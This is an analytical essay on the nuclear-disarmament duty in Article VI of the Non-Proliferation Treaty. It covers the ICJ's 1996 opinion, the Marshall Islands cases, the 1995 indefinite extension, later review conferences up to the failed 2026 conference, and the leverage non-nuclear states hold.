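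The unanimous conclusion also differs from Article VI. In the treaty, the phrase about strict international control describes general disarmament. The judges applied it to nuclear disarmament and left general disarmament out, so under their wording the nuclear powers could not put off nuclear disarmament until the world gave up its armies. The judges also did not mention the NPT or its parties. This left open the possibility that the duty binds states outside the treaty as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. The court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, thought that it does. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, he presented this as his own view, which went further than the court's conclusions.

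The opinion does not bind any state, because an advisory opinion is legal advice to the UN body that requested it. In December 1996, the General Assembly used the advice to call for negotiations to begin the following year on a convention to ban and eliminate nuclear weapons. Two decades later, it was still passing a similar resolution every year.

A more serious objection to the court's reading is that no state can conclude a negotiation by itself. Suppose Britain offered to scrap its arsenal as part of an agreement and Russia refused to discuss one. Britain would have failed to reach the result through no fault of its own. Ford argues that the treaty's members might collectively have fallen short of such a duty, but that it would be hard to say which of them had broken it. A defender of the court's reading can reply that a state breaks the duty only when its own behaviour prevents agreement.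 This is reasonable, but it judges states by their conduct, which is close to the standard the court called insufficient.

### Ford's reading: states owe an honest attempt

Ford first argues that Article VI requires states only to "pursue" negotiations, which they can do without concluding them. The drafters wrote firmer duties elsewhere in the treaty. Under Article II non-nuclear states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III each of them "undertakes to accept" inspections. If the drafters had wanted to require states to conclude negotiations, they could easily have said so.

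Ford also cites the preamble, where the parties declare only an "intention" to move towards disarmament and say that easing international tension will make disarmament easier. He infers that the burden is shared, since every government is supposed to help create the conditions in which the nuclear powers could disarm.

Ford's third premise is the drafting history. The superpowers refused to include specific disarmament measures in the treaty, and delegates pointed dissatisfied states to the review conferences instead. Ford quotes the American negotiator Gerard Smith as saying that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". On this argument, a state's compliance with the article depends only on whether it makes a genuine effort to negotiate.

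Ford dismisses the court's contrary view as a *dictum*, a remark on a point that was not before the judges. The General Assembly had asked about the threat and use of nuclear weapons, not what Article VI means. According to Ford, Judge Stephen Schwebel described the conclusion the same way, though he voted for it. Ford even suggests that the court exceeded its powers by commenting. That seems too strong, because the judges had to survey the treaties on nuclear weapons to answer the question. Still, the states before them had less reason to argue the meaning of Article VI fully.

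The negotiating record mostly supports Ford's view that states have no duty to conclude an agreement, since even Mexico and Sweden, which did most to shape the article, did not demand such a duty. Ford's argument from the preamble is less convincing, because Sweden's late insertion of the word "nuclear" before "disarmament" would have had little point if nuclear disarmament could come only as part of general disarmament. The rejection of a list of measures means that no particular measure is compulsory, but a state that refused every proposed measure could still be acting in bad faith.

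The main problem with Ford's reading is that a breach would be almost impossible to prove. He accepts that judging a government's seriousness is "necessarily subjective", that the evidence will usually be incomplete, and that no country would admit to negotiating in bad faith. He also holds that a state that does not negotiate at all may still not be in breach, because it may lack serious partners. Each nuclear power could then cite the others' behaviour as its reason for waiting, and all of them could keep their weapons permanently without any one of them clearly breaking the article.

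Ford answers that a reasonable observer can still infer bad faith from circumstantial evidence, as inspectors sometimes must when they judge the purpose of a suspicious nuclear programme. That is true, but someone must have the authority to draw the inference, and the Marshall Islands tried to get a court to do so.

### The Marshall Islands cases, 2014 to 2016

The Marshall Islands is a small Pacific country where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958. It joined the NPT in 1995. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications at the ICJ against all nine nuclear powers, accusing each of failing its duty to negotiate.

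Only Britain, India and Pakistan had to answer the Marshall Islands' claims. The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Some states do this in advance with a general declaration, as these three and the Marshall Islands had. The Marshall Islands invited the other six nuclear states, the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea, to accept jurisdiction for this dispute alone, and none did. As a result, the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, never appeared before the court.

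The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the judgment in the British case, sets out the Marshall Islands' claims. The Marshall Islands followed the 1996 opinion closely and accused Britain of failing both to pursue negotiations and to conclude them. It argued that Britain also breached its duty by improving its arsenal and planning to keep it indefinitely. Because Article VI binds every party, it also claimed that Britain was preventing non-nuclear states from carrying out their own share of the duty. It asked for an order giving Britain one year to comply, if necessary by itself starting negotiations on a disarmament convention, and did not seek compensation. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so a case against them had to rest on customary law.

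Britain raised five objections. The first was that no legal dispute had existed when the case began, and the judges dealt only with that one. Two others were that conditions in the two countries' declarations ruled the case out. The last two were that the court could not proceed without the other nuclear powers and that a judgment would have no practical effect.

The majority said that a dispute could exist only if Britain was aware, or "could not have been unaware", that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to "intensify efforts" on disarmament, which the majority took as encouragement, not accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegate declared that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations,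 but did not mention Britain or specify what it had done wrong. Britain had not attended the conference. Nobody had raised the matter with British officials when they visited the Marshall Islands before the case.

The two countries had voted on opposite sides of a 2013 General Assembly resolution that called for urgent compliance with disarmament obligations. The majority gave this little weight because the resolution contained many different proposals. It also held that filing the lawsuit could not create the dispute required for the court to hear it. The court gave much the same reasons in its rulings on India and Pakistan, except for those about Britain's absence from Nayarit and the voting record.

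| Respondent | Vote that no dispute existed | Vote that the case could not go on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8 to 8, decided by the president's casting vote | 9 to 7 |
| India | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 | 10 to 6 |

One International Court of Justice judge in the British case wrote that the awareness test was a "clear and undesirable departure" from earlier decisions. The test produced an odd outcome, since by 2016 the two governments clearly disagreed. Bedjaoui, whom the Marshall Islands had appointed as an additional judge, was among the eight who voted against Britain's objection.

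Judge Peter Tomka, another of the eight, accepted in *Separate opinion of Judge Tomka* that a dispute existed, but still voted to end the case. He argued that disarmament needs cooperation between all states, particularly the nuclear ones, and that the court could not assess one of them without considering the others. His objection would have been much harder to overcome than the majority's, because a government can create a dispute by sending a letter of complaint but cannot make Russia or the United States appear in court.

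Britain soon removed the chance of a second attempt. Its revised declaration of February 2017, which the court publishes as *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes any dispute related to nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accept jurisdiction and take part. Alan Duncan (2017) announced the change in *International Court of Justice*, a written statement to Parliament that cited the Marshall Islands case. The Australian magazine Inside Story quotes his explanation that nobody could meaningfully judge Britain's conduct on disarmament "in isolation". The revision was legal because Britain had accepted the court's jurisdiction voluntarily and could narrow its acceptance at any time.

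The Marshall Islands also failed in the American courts. In *Republic of the Marsh. Is. v. United States* (McKeown), a federal appeals court held that Article VI is not "self-executing", meaning that American judges cannot enforce it directly and so could not order the government to negotiate.

### The duties of the non-nuclear states

Under the NPT, a non-nuclear state can keep its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons whatever other governments do, and IAEA inspectors can check that none of its nuclear material is missing. Article VI, which covers the nuclear powers' side of the exchange, sets no comparable quantity for inspectors to check.

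| | Non-nuclear states (Articles II and III) | Disarmament (Article VI) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | Stay without nuclear weapons and accept inspections | Pursue negotiations |
| Can it comply alone? | Yes | Only in part, since negotiation needs partners |
| When | From joining, with time to arrange inspections | No date for disarmament |
| Who checks | IAEA inspectors | Nobody, apart from other members at review conferences |
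| What can follow a breach | The IAEA can refer violations of inspection agreements to the Security Council | Criticism, or a court case if the accused state accepts jurisdiction |

Enforcement against non-nuclear states also has weaknesses. Ford (2014) points out in *Evaluating the NPT* that no international body can formally find a country in breach of the NPT itself. The IAEA can report only on compliance with inspection agreements, and referral to the Security Council can be slow. Inspectors exposed North Korea's plutonium plant but never detected Libya's secret programme. Even so, a non-nuclear state that cheats risks discovery by an outside body and then sanctions.

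A nuclear-weapon state does not face that risk over Article VI. The five nuclear-weapon states are the Security Council's five permanent members, so if another government brought a complaint there, each could veto action against itself. They also control the main institution that punishes non-nuclear states for breaking their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which is more precise than the promise in Article VI.

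### What this does to the value of the promise

A promise gives its recipient leverage if the recipient can tell when it has been broken and can respond. Non-nuclear states have trouble doing either under Article VI. A country that joins the NPT gives up the bomb at once, while the treaty sets no date for the nuclear powers to do their part. If a non-nuclear state decides after twenty years that they have not tried hard enough, it cannot recover those years of restraint. A careful government in 1968 would therefore have put little value on the promise and joined only if the treaty's other benefits, chiefly fewer nuclear-armed neighbours, were sufficient.

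The promise still made disarmament a legitimate demand and obliged the nuclear powers to explain themselves. Ford, for example, wrote his 2007 article partly because he feared that other governments were using accusations under Article VI as an excuse to neglect non-proliferation. In it he defended the American record at length, noting that the United States had dismantled more than 13,000 nuclear weapons since 1988 and had agreed to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012.

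In his 2014 lecture, Ford attributed the reductions to the end of the Cold War and said the NPT deserved no credit for them. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because a state can comply with a duty that did not influence its decisions. But it means that the cuts he offered as proof of American good faith are not evidence that non-nuclear states had any leverage.

Non-nuclear states remain bound by their own obligations even if the nuclear powers fail to disarm. BASIC argues that when progress on disarmament stops, the treaty keeps its legal force but loses legitimacy and the confidence of its members. How much that loss matters to the nuclear powers depends on how non-nuclear states can act on their dissatisfaction. The wording of Article VI at least lets them keep raising it, because neither side can prove whether a nuclear power that still has its weapons has tried hard enough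 to disarm.

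## Pressure through treaty extension and review, 1970 to 2026

Non-nuclear states can complain about disarmament at every Review Conference, but the NPT's future depended on them only in 1995. That year, a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. The nuclear-weapon states wanted a permanent treaty and needed other governments' support to get it.

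Earlier reviews had put much less at risk. Non-nuclear states refused to agree to a final document in 1980, and again in 1990 in a dispute over a ban on nuclear tests, but the treaty carried on as before. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) compares the sizes of the American delegations, which suggest that the United States cared much more about 1995. It sent 12 people to the first review in 1975, 25 in 1985, and 58 in 1995, when Vice President Al Gore led the delegation.

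### The options in 1995

Article X allowed several kinds of extension. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, Jean du Preez (2026) recalls five options that his fellow South African diplomat Peter Goosen set out for ministers shortly before the conference.

| Option | What happens when a period ends | Leverage left to non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There are no periods | None from renewal |
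| One fixed period | The treaty ends | A deadline, but no way to renew |
| Successive periods, automatic renewal | The treaty continues unless a majority stops it | Some, if critics can assemble a majority |
| Successive periods, renewal by vote | The treaty ends unless a majority renews it | More, since its supporters must assemble a majority |
| Successive periods with conditions | The parties review conditions such as progress on disarmament | Most, if they agree on what counts as progress |

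Most opponents of a permanent treaty belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War blocs. Many favoured renewal every 25 years but disagreed on whether it should be automatic. A deadlock could end the treaty if renewal needed a vote, but not if renewal was automatic.

American officials argued that a deadlock at the 1995 conference would not end the NPT. Thomas Graham, who later ran the American extension campaign, had written in 1989 that without a decision the treaty would stay in force until the parties agreed otherwise. Other experts thought a failed conference would make the treaty's legal status uncertain. But if Graham was right, opponents could gain little by preventing a decision.

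### How the United States built a majority

The treaty had 178 parties when the conference met, so a permanent extension needed 90 votes. A week before the opening, American intelligence analysts counted about 92 supporters, some 30 more than in January. But *The NPT Extension Conference* (1995), a declassified report by the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, warned that success was "by no means assured", because many governments would decide at the last moment. The analysts expected a public ballot to help keep supporters in line. According to the report, opponents argued that non-nuclear states needed to keep "a source of leverage" over the nuclear powers.

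Attendance mattered because Article X requires a majority of all parties, so an absence counts as a vote against. Only 84 of 140 parties had attended in 1990. Craig and colleagues describe how the United States proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states have permanent missions. The United States also encouraged several tiny South Pacific countries to join the treaty in time to vote, and its Department of Energy paid to fly in a representative of Palau. In the end, 175 parties attended.

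The United States also put pressure on individual governments. President Bill Clinton sent what the New York Times called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Shortly before the conference, his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, pointed out that an American aid package had just saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned when his government dropped its opposition, and blamed outside pressure for the change. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, whose country campaigned for a permanent treaty, accepted that powerful states had applied pressure but denied that it explained the result.

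Canada collected signatures for a proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), 111 states eventually sponsored it, while 14 sponsored Indonesia's rival plan for 25-year periods. Du Preez doubts that all of Canada's sponsors were committed. Some non-aligned delegates told the South Africans privately that they had signed without instructions from home. Two advocacy groups that surveyed the opening statements found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension. The United States probably had its majority by the final week, but it could not be sure how many signatories would vote for the proposal, so it had a reason to offer something in return for their support.

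South Africa, which had built and then dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, supplied the terms for the extension. It had considered extending the treaty for successive periods, but on 1 and 2 April Deputy President Thabo Mbeki decided to support a permanent treaty accompanied by a set of disarmament principles, which Goosen and du Preez drafted overnight. Clinton had written to President Nelson Mandela in February asking for support. Craig and colleagues think South Africa's need for investment and aid limited its choices, but du Preez, who handled the correspondence, found no evidence that American pressure influenced Mbeki. Both accounts may be partly right, since a government can agree with a powerful partner and still notice the benefits of doing so.

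### What the non-nuclear states received

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, used the South African draft as the basis for negotiations among about 25 delegations. On 11 May 1995 the parties adopted three decisions and a resolution. NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* reproduces them in full:

- Stronger reviews: conferences would continue every five years, with a preparatory meeting in each of the three years before. They would look at future steps as well as past performance.
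- Principles and objectives: the parties called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, immediate negotiations to ban the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
- Extension: the treaty would continue indefinitely.
- The Middle East: all states in the region should join the NPT, accept inspections and work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

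Arab governments had demanded the Middle East resolution because Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. The United States refused to let the resolution name Israel. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), Arab states accepted milder wording after Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to sponsor the text themselves.

Delegates never agreed on a voting procedure for the extension, and Dhanapala found a way to avoid a vote. He asked them to agree that a majority supported indefinite extension, which opponents could accept without supporting extension themselves. Malaysia said immediately afterwards that there was no consensus for the extension and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. It called the outcome a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. Nigeria warned that a permanent treaty without a disarmament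 timetable would remove the urgency from negotiations.

Iran described the result as a "conditional" extension because the parties had adopted the disarmament principles alongside it. The nuclear-weapon states treated the decisions as separate, and they had the better legal case. The extension decision emphasises the other two decisions, but no clause ends or shortens the treaty if the nuclear-weapon states ignore them.

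### Whether they gave away their leverage

The decision on renewal was the one source of leverage that the treaty gave to all non-nuclear states together. Craig and colleagues argue that these states surrendered their only leverage in exchange for promises nobody could enforce, but some governments could still withhold territory or cooperation. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, believed the non-nuclear states had "squandered a unique opportunity", and China and France soon gave him more reason to think so. The principles had asked the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban was in force, yet China tested a weapon on 15 May, four days after the decision, and in June France announced a new series of up to eight tests.

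The main reply is that non-nuclear states would have suffered most if the treaty had lapsed. The five nuclear-weapon states would have kept their arsenals, while the neighbours of a country like Iraq would have lost a legal barrier against its bomb programme. South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference that his country had joined for its own security and could not accept the treaty's termination. Because non-nuclear states needed the treaty, any threat to end it was not very convincing, especially when the nuclear-weapon states insisted that the treaty would continue anyway.

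Du Preez thinks the parties might have been unable to renew the treaty if a renewal had been due after 25 years. It would have come up around the 2022 Review Conference, which met months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and could not even agree on a final document.

That is a strong objection to renewal by vote, but not to automatic renewal, under which a quarrel between Russia and its critics could not have ended the treaty unless a majority voted to end it. Malaysia made much the same point at the conference, arguing that rolling periods would in effect extend the treaty indefinitely while keeping a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear-weapon states' performance. The leverage would still have been modest, since few governments would have wanted to vote to end the treaty.

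Even so, the prospect of an uncertain vote had some effect on the nuclear powers. In the months before the conference, they dropped two unpopular demands in the test-ban negotiations, one for permission to conduct some safety tests and the other for an easy way out of the test ban after ten years. They also updated their security promises to non-nuclear states and announced further withdrawals of weapons. The Acronym Institute links these moves to the campaign for extension, and the American intelligence report describes recent concessions as efforts to widen support. Automatic renewal would have given the nuclear powers a similar deadline every 25 years. It is impossible to know whether a harder line in 1995 could have won automatic renewal, because most opponents gave up when they saw that they would lose a vote.

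### The 13 steps and the 2010 action plan

The nuclear-weapon states resisted the stronger review process almost as soon as it began. The Acronym Institute reports that at the preparatory meetings of 1997 to 1999, these states seemed to regret having agreed to so much and opposed new ways of monitoring disarmament. The 1998 meeting collapsed as the United States and Egypt disagreed over the status of the Middle East resolution.

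In June 1998 a group of middle powers formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. By the 2000 Review Conference its members were Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden (which left in 2013). The Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000) describes them as states friendly to the United States. In December 1999 the coalition won a General Assembly vote on its programme by 114 to 13, with 39 abstentions. Almost all the votes in favour in the Assembly's committee had come from members and observers of the Non-Aligned Movement, so the coalition could claim to speak for far more than seven countries.

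It then negotiated privately with the nuclear-weapon states, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. The 2000 conference adopted the result as 13 "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals. That wording was firmer than the "ultimate goal" of earlier statements.

The coalition obtained this undertaking after the treaty had become permanent, so non-nuclear states must have had ways to get promises besides refusing renewal. The nuclear-weapon states still wanted other governments' help with export controls and sanctions, and a failed conference so soon after 1995 would have embarrassed them. They also gave up little, because the undertaking set no date.

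The 2005 conference failed, partly because the United States no longer wanted to stand by the 2000 commitments. In 2010, with a new American president in office, the parties adopted an action plan that included 22 actions on disarmament (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). They also agreed to hold a meeting in 2012 on the Middle East zone.

| Commitment | Year made | Score | What happened |
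|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all nuclear tests | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Partly done | States concluded a treaty in 1996, but it is not in force |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Abandoned in practice | Negotiations have not begun |
| Reduce arsenals systematically | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Partly done | The United States and Russia made large cuts, but no talks on further cuts are under way |
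| Preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | 2000 | Abandoned | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Bring New START into force | 2010 | Done | It took effect in 2011 and expired in 2026 |
| Hold a conference on a Middle East zone in 2012 | 2010 | Abandoned | The organisers postponed it and never held it |

The one clear success is weak evidence of leverage, because the United States and Russia had signed New START the month before the 2010 conference opened. The test ban is better evidence, because non-nuclear states had asked for it since before the NPT existed and the nuclear powers had refused for decades.

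### The test-ban treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1994. In August 1996 India blocked the text, partly because it set no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The vote met the NPT parties' 1996 deadline.

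The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in an annex, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. Nine of these ratifications are missing: those of the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea, Egypt and Iran. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Egypt has not ratified even though it belongs to the New Agenda Coalition and is a leading advocate of disarmament. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), published by the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network. This brought the treaty no closer to entering into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

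The ban has nevertheless influenced behaviour. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a nuclear test since 1996, and the monitoring network makes a test hard to hide. This restraint now looks less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which they deny.

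Pressure from non-nuclear states probably affected the timing and terms of the test ban treaty more than the decision to stop testing. The lack of a test ban had been their chief complaint in 1990, and the nuclear powers made concessions on its terms just before the extension decision. But Craig and colleagues point out that by the mid-1990s the major nuclear powers had carried out enough tests to maintain their weapons for the foreseeable future. A ban would mainly obstruct newcomers. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanently extended, non-nuclear states had little leverage over ratification of the test ban, though it is hard to see how a renewal vote would have changed the Senate's mind.

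### How the consensus rule works

Consensus at a Review Conference means that no party objects to the final document. The rules of procedure ask delegates to make every effort to reach consensus but allow a majority vote as a last resort. No conference has adopted a final document by vote. Non-nuclear states could easily outvote the five nuclear-weapon states, but they have good reason not to insist on it, because a text adopted over those five states' objections would record other countries' demands instead of the nuclear-weapon states' promises.

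| Conference | Agreed final document? | Main obstacle or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | First review |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament |
| 1985 | Yes | Washington and Moscow cooperated |
| 1990 | No | Test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disarmament, although the parties extended the treaty |
| 2000 | Yes | 13 steps |
| 2005 | No | The agenda and the standing of the 2000 commitments |
| 2010 | Yes | Action plan |
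| 2015 | No | Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No | Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Consensus helps the weaker side because it gives Ireland the same veto as the United States. Nuclear-weapon states like a conference to approve their record, and other states can block that approval. In 1995 all five defended their records in the committee on disarmament, and all except China listed reductions they had made. France also presented a European Union statement declaring that the arms race had ceased. Austria, Ireland and Sweden refused to endorse the statement, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). The committee remained deadlocked, and the conference ended without the usual final declaration.

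The rule also allows any nuclear-weapon state to strike out a commitment it dislikes. A failed conference leaves every arsenal unchanged, which suits a government that wants no new obligations. Non-nuclear states leave without the commitments they came for and must wait five years to try again, so they are under more pressure to accept a weak text.

States' preferences about voting rules depend on whether they have a majority. Before the 1995 conference, the United States was prepared to win by a bare majority, while many non-aligned states wanted near-consensus. On disarmament, the non-nuclear states have the majority, and frustration with consensus later led many of them to negotiate the ban treaty under majority voting.

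A conference president can make it politically harder to block a draft by formally putting it to the conference, which forces any objector to reject it in public (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). This works best when a single state opposes nearly all the others and cares about its reputation.

### The failures of 2015 and 2022

At the 2015 review conference, Arab governments wanted a firm plan for the regional conference that had not taken place in 2012, and the United States blocked the final document over the proposal. Arab states had accepted the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 partly in exchange for the Middle East resolution. By 2015 they could refuse a final document if the resolution went unfulfilled, but they could not reverse the extension.

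In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement on a document because it objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Non-nuclear states had withheld their consent over disarmament in 1980 and 1990, but this time a nuclear-weapon state did so because of its own war.

### The 2026 conference

Delegates from about 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early to leave more time for negotiation. By the last day one paragraph was still openly in dispute. It expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements and said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

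The United States insisted that the draft name Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Viet thought more than one section lacked consensus, but called the paragraph on Iran a very important reason for the failure. He decided not to put the draft to the conference, so no government had to block it publicly. The United States then proposed separately adopting the passages on improving the review process. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected.

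The draft had already lost most of its disarmament content. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed bitterly about one another's arsenals. The United States criticised China's build-up, and China replied that Washington was trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others. Yet Flatoff and Kimball found that the five worked together to remove specific commitments from successive drafts. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Daryl Kimball, 2026) reports that they would not accept a call to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft asked them for "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions", which is less than Article VI, written in 1968, requires.

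The UN account lists other items that were similarly dropped or weakened, including a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to New START, moratoriums on producing fissile material, and criticism of the expansion of arsenals. Earlier drafts required nuclear-weapon states to present progress reports and answer questions in every review cycle. In the last version, Elbahtimy notes, they would do so only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary", and without the promised interactive discussion. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) quotes Kimball's charge that the five nuclear-weapon states used "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear states, but it gives no examples.

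Most parties insisted on keeping one disarmament passage, and it survived American opposition. The last draft still underlined the need for nuclear-weapon states to ratify the CTBT and maintain their moratoriums on testing, and it praised the monitoring network. The majority could not stop deletions that all five nuclear-weapon states agreed on, but it probably succeeded here because the five were divided. China told the conference that it supported the treaty's aims, and Britain and France had ratified it long ago, which left the United States largely on its own.

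An agreed document would therefore have been only a small victory for non-nuclear states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes even the draft as a significant retreat from earlier commitments. Elbahtimy, who watched the conference's last day, found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the draft was adopted.

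Ireland issued a statement afterwards for the New Agenda Coalition, which now also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The members said they "would have expected to see more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", particularly since many non-nuclear states had shown it. In 2000 the coalition had negotiated 13 steps directly with the nuclear-weapon states. Two months before the 2026 conference, Du Preez wrote that the coalition was still credible but had lost its vision, and that relations between middle powers and the nuclear-weapon states had become "poisonous". The next Review Conference is due in 2031. A Dutch-backed proposal to hold it a year earlier also failed to win consensus.

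## Whether non-nuclear states could credibly threaten to stop cooperating

Since the NPT became permanent in 1995, non-nuclear states have had no renewal vote to bargain with, but they can still threaten to cooperate less. A government can refuse stricter inspections, decline to punish a country that breaks the rules, or leave the treaty. Most governments would lose little by taking either of the first two steps, but these do the nuclear powers little harm. Leaving would do more harm, but it would be a bad choice for nearly every member.

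### The linkage argument

The claim that non-nuclear states can obtain disarmament through linkage rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Non-nuclear states care about disarmament.
2. They will cooperate less against proliferation if disarmament stalls.
3. The nuclear powers value that cooperation more than the weapons or options they would have to give up.
4. The nuclear powers will therefore disarm.

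The argument also assumes that the nuclear powers have no easier way than disarmament to keep other states' cooperation. A weaker version claims only that progress on disarmament would help non-proliferation to some extent. That could be true even if it never led a nuclear power to give up a warhead.

In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf defends the weaker version. He compared the reasoning on both sides rather than running a statistical test. His summary for the Belfer Center, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes direct from indirect linkage. In direct linkage, one country's arsenal leads another to seek its own, as Indian elites often cite China's bomb as a reason for India's. In indirect linkage, disappointed governments stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for some other country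 to build a bomb. Some critics predict instead that cuts to the American arsenal would leave allies less protected and push them to arm.

Knopf looked for each effect in five areas: security, bargaining within the treaty, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He found that neither side's arguments hold everywhere, and inferred that some linkage probably exists but varies in strength by case. He expects a renewed commitment to disarmament to have a "modest" overall effect. His inference is sound, but it would also hold if the effect were too small to influence a nuclear power.

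### How much non-nuclear states care

Many non-nuclear governments want disarmament, but fewer want it enough to weaken a treaty that helps keep their neighbours from arming. Knopf's best reason for expecting them to act anyway is that people who think they have been cheated in a bargain often retaliate even when it hurts them. Non-nuclear states say that others keep asking them for new commitments while the nuclear powers neglect their own old ones. Such resentment can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would be against a state's interests.

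Knopf also argues that non-nuclear states pay less attention to warhead numbers than to signs that a nuclear power plans to keep its weapons forever. By that standard, American ratification of the test-ban treaty would count for more than scrapping old warheads. American officials usually defend their record with warhead numbers, so they may not be addressing what other governments object to.

Several of the countries most able to build nuclear weapons, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, are under American nuclear protection. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of research on nuclear policy, cite a study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber which supports the view that such protection reduces a country's incentive to build its own bomb. If these countries threatened to acquire weapons, it would more likely be because they feared losing American protection than because disarmament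 was too slow. Cuts to the American arsenal need not alarm them, however, because Knopf's earlier research found that allies judge a guarantee mainly by their relationship with Washington and how closely it consults them, not by the size of its arsenal.

### Votes and inspections

A vote on Iran in 2026 suggests that stalled disarmament had not sharply reduced support for enforcing the NPT. New START expired in February, and the Review Conference failed in May. On 9 September, the IAEA's 35-member board still voted to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, three voted against and eight abstained.

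The board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran in February 2006. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, while Russia and China voted in favour. In 2026 Russia and China voted against, and Niger was the only non-nuclear state to join them. After twenty more years of frustration over disarmament, the board's non-nuclear members had not turned against enforcement. The rise in abstentions is weak evidence of linkage, because American and Israeli attacks on Iran had given governments a separate reason to hesitate. The board's membership also rotates, so the countries voting in 2026 were not the same group as in 2006.

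Governments have been more willing to refuse new obligations. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Carl Robichaud, who funds nuclear-risk work at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that it is in force in about 140 states. Non-nuclear states have resisted making it compulsory. Adam Scheinman, a former American non-proliferation envoy, writes in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (2020) that they have also held up rules to discourage abuse of the withdrawal clause and limits on the spread of technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found no direct evidence that progress on arms control wins support for tighter rules, but could see governments withholding support because of slow disarmament.

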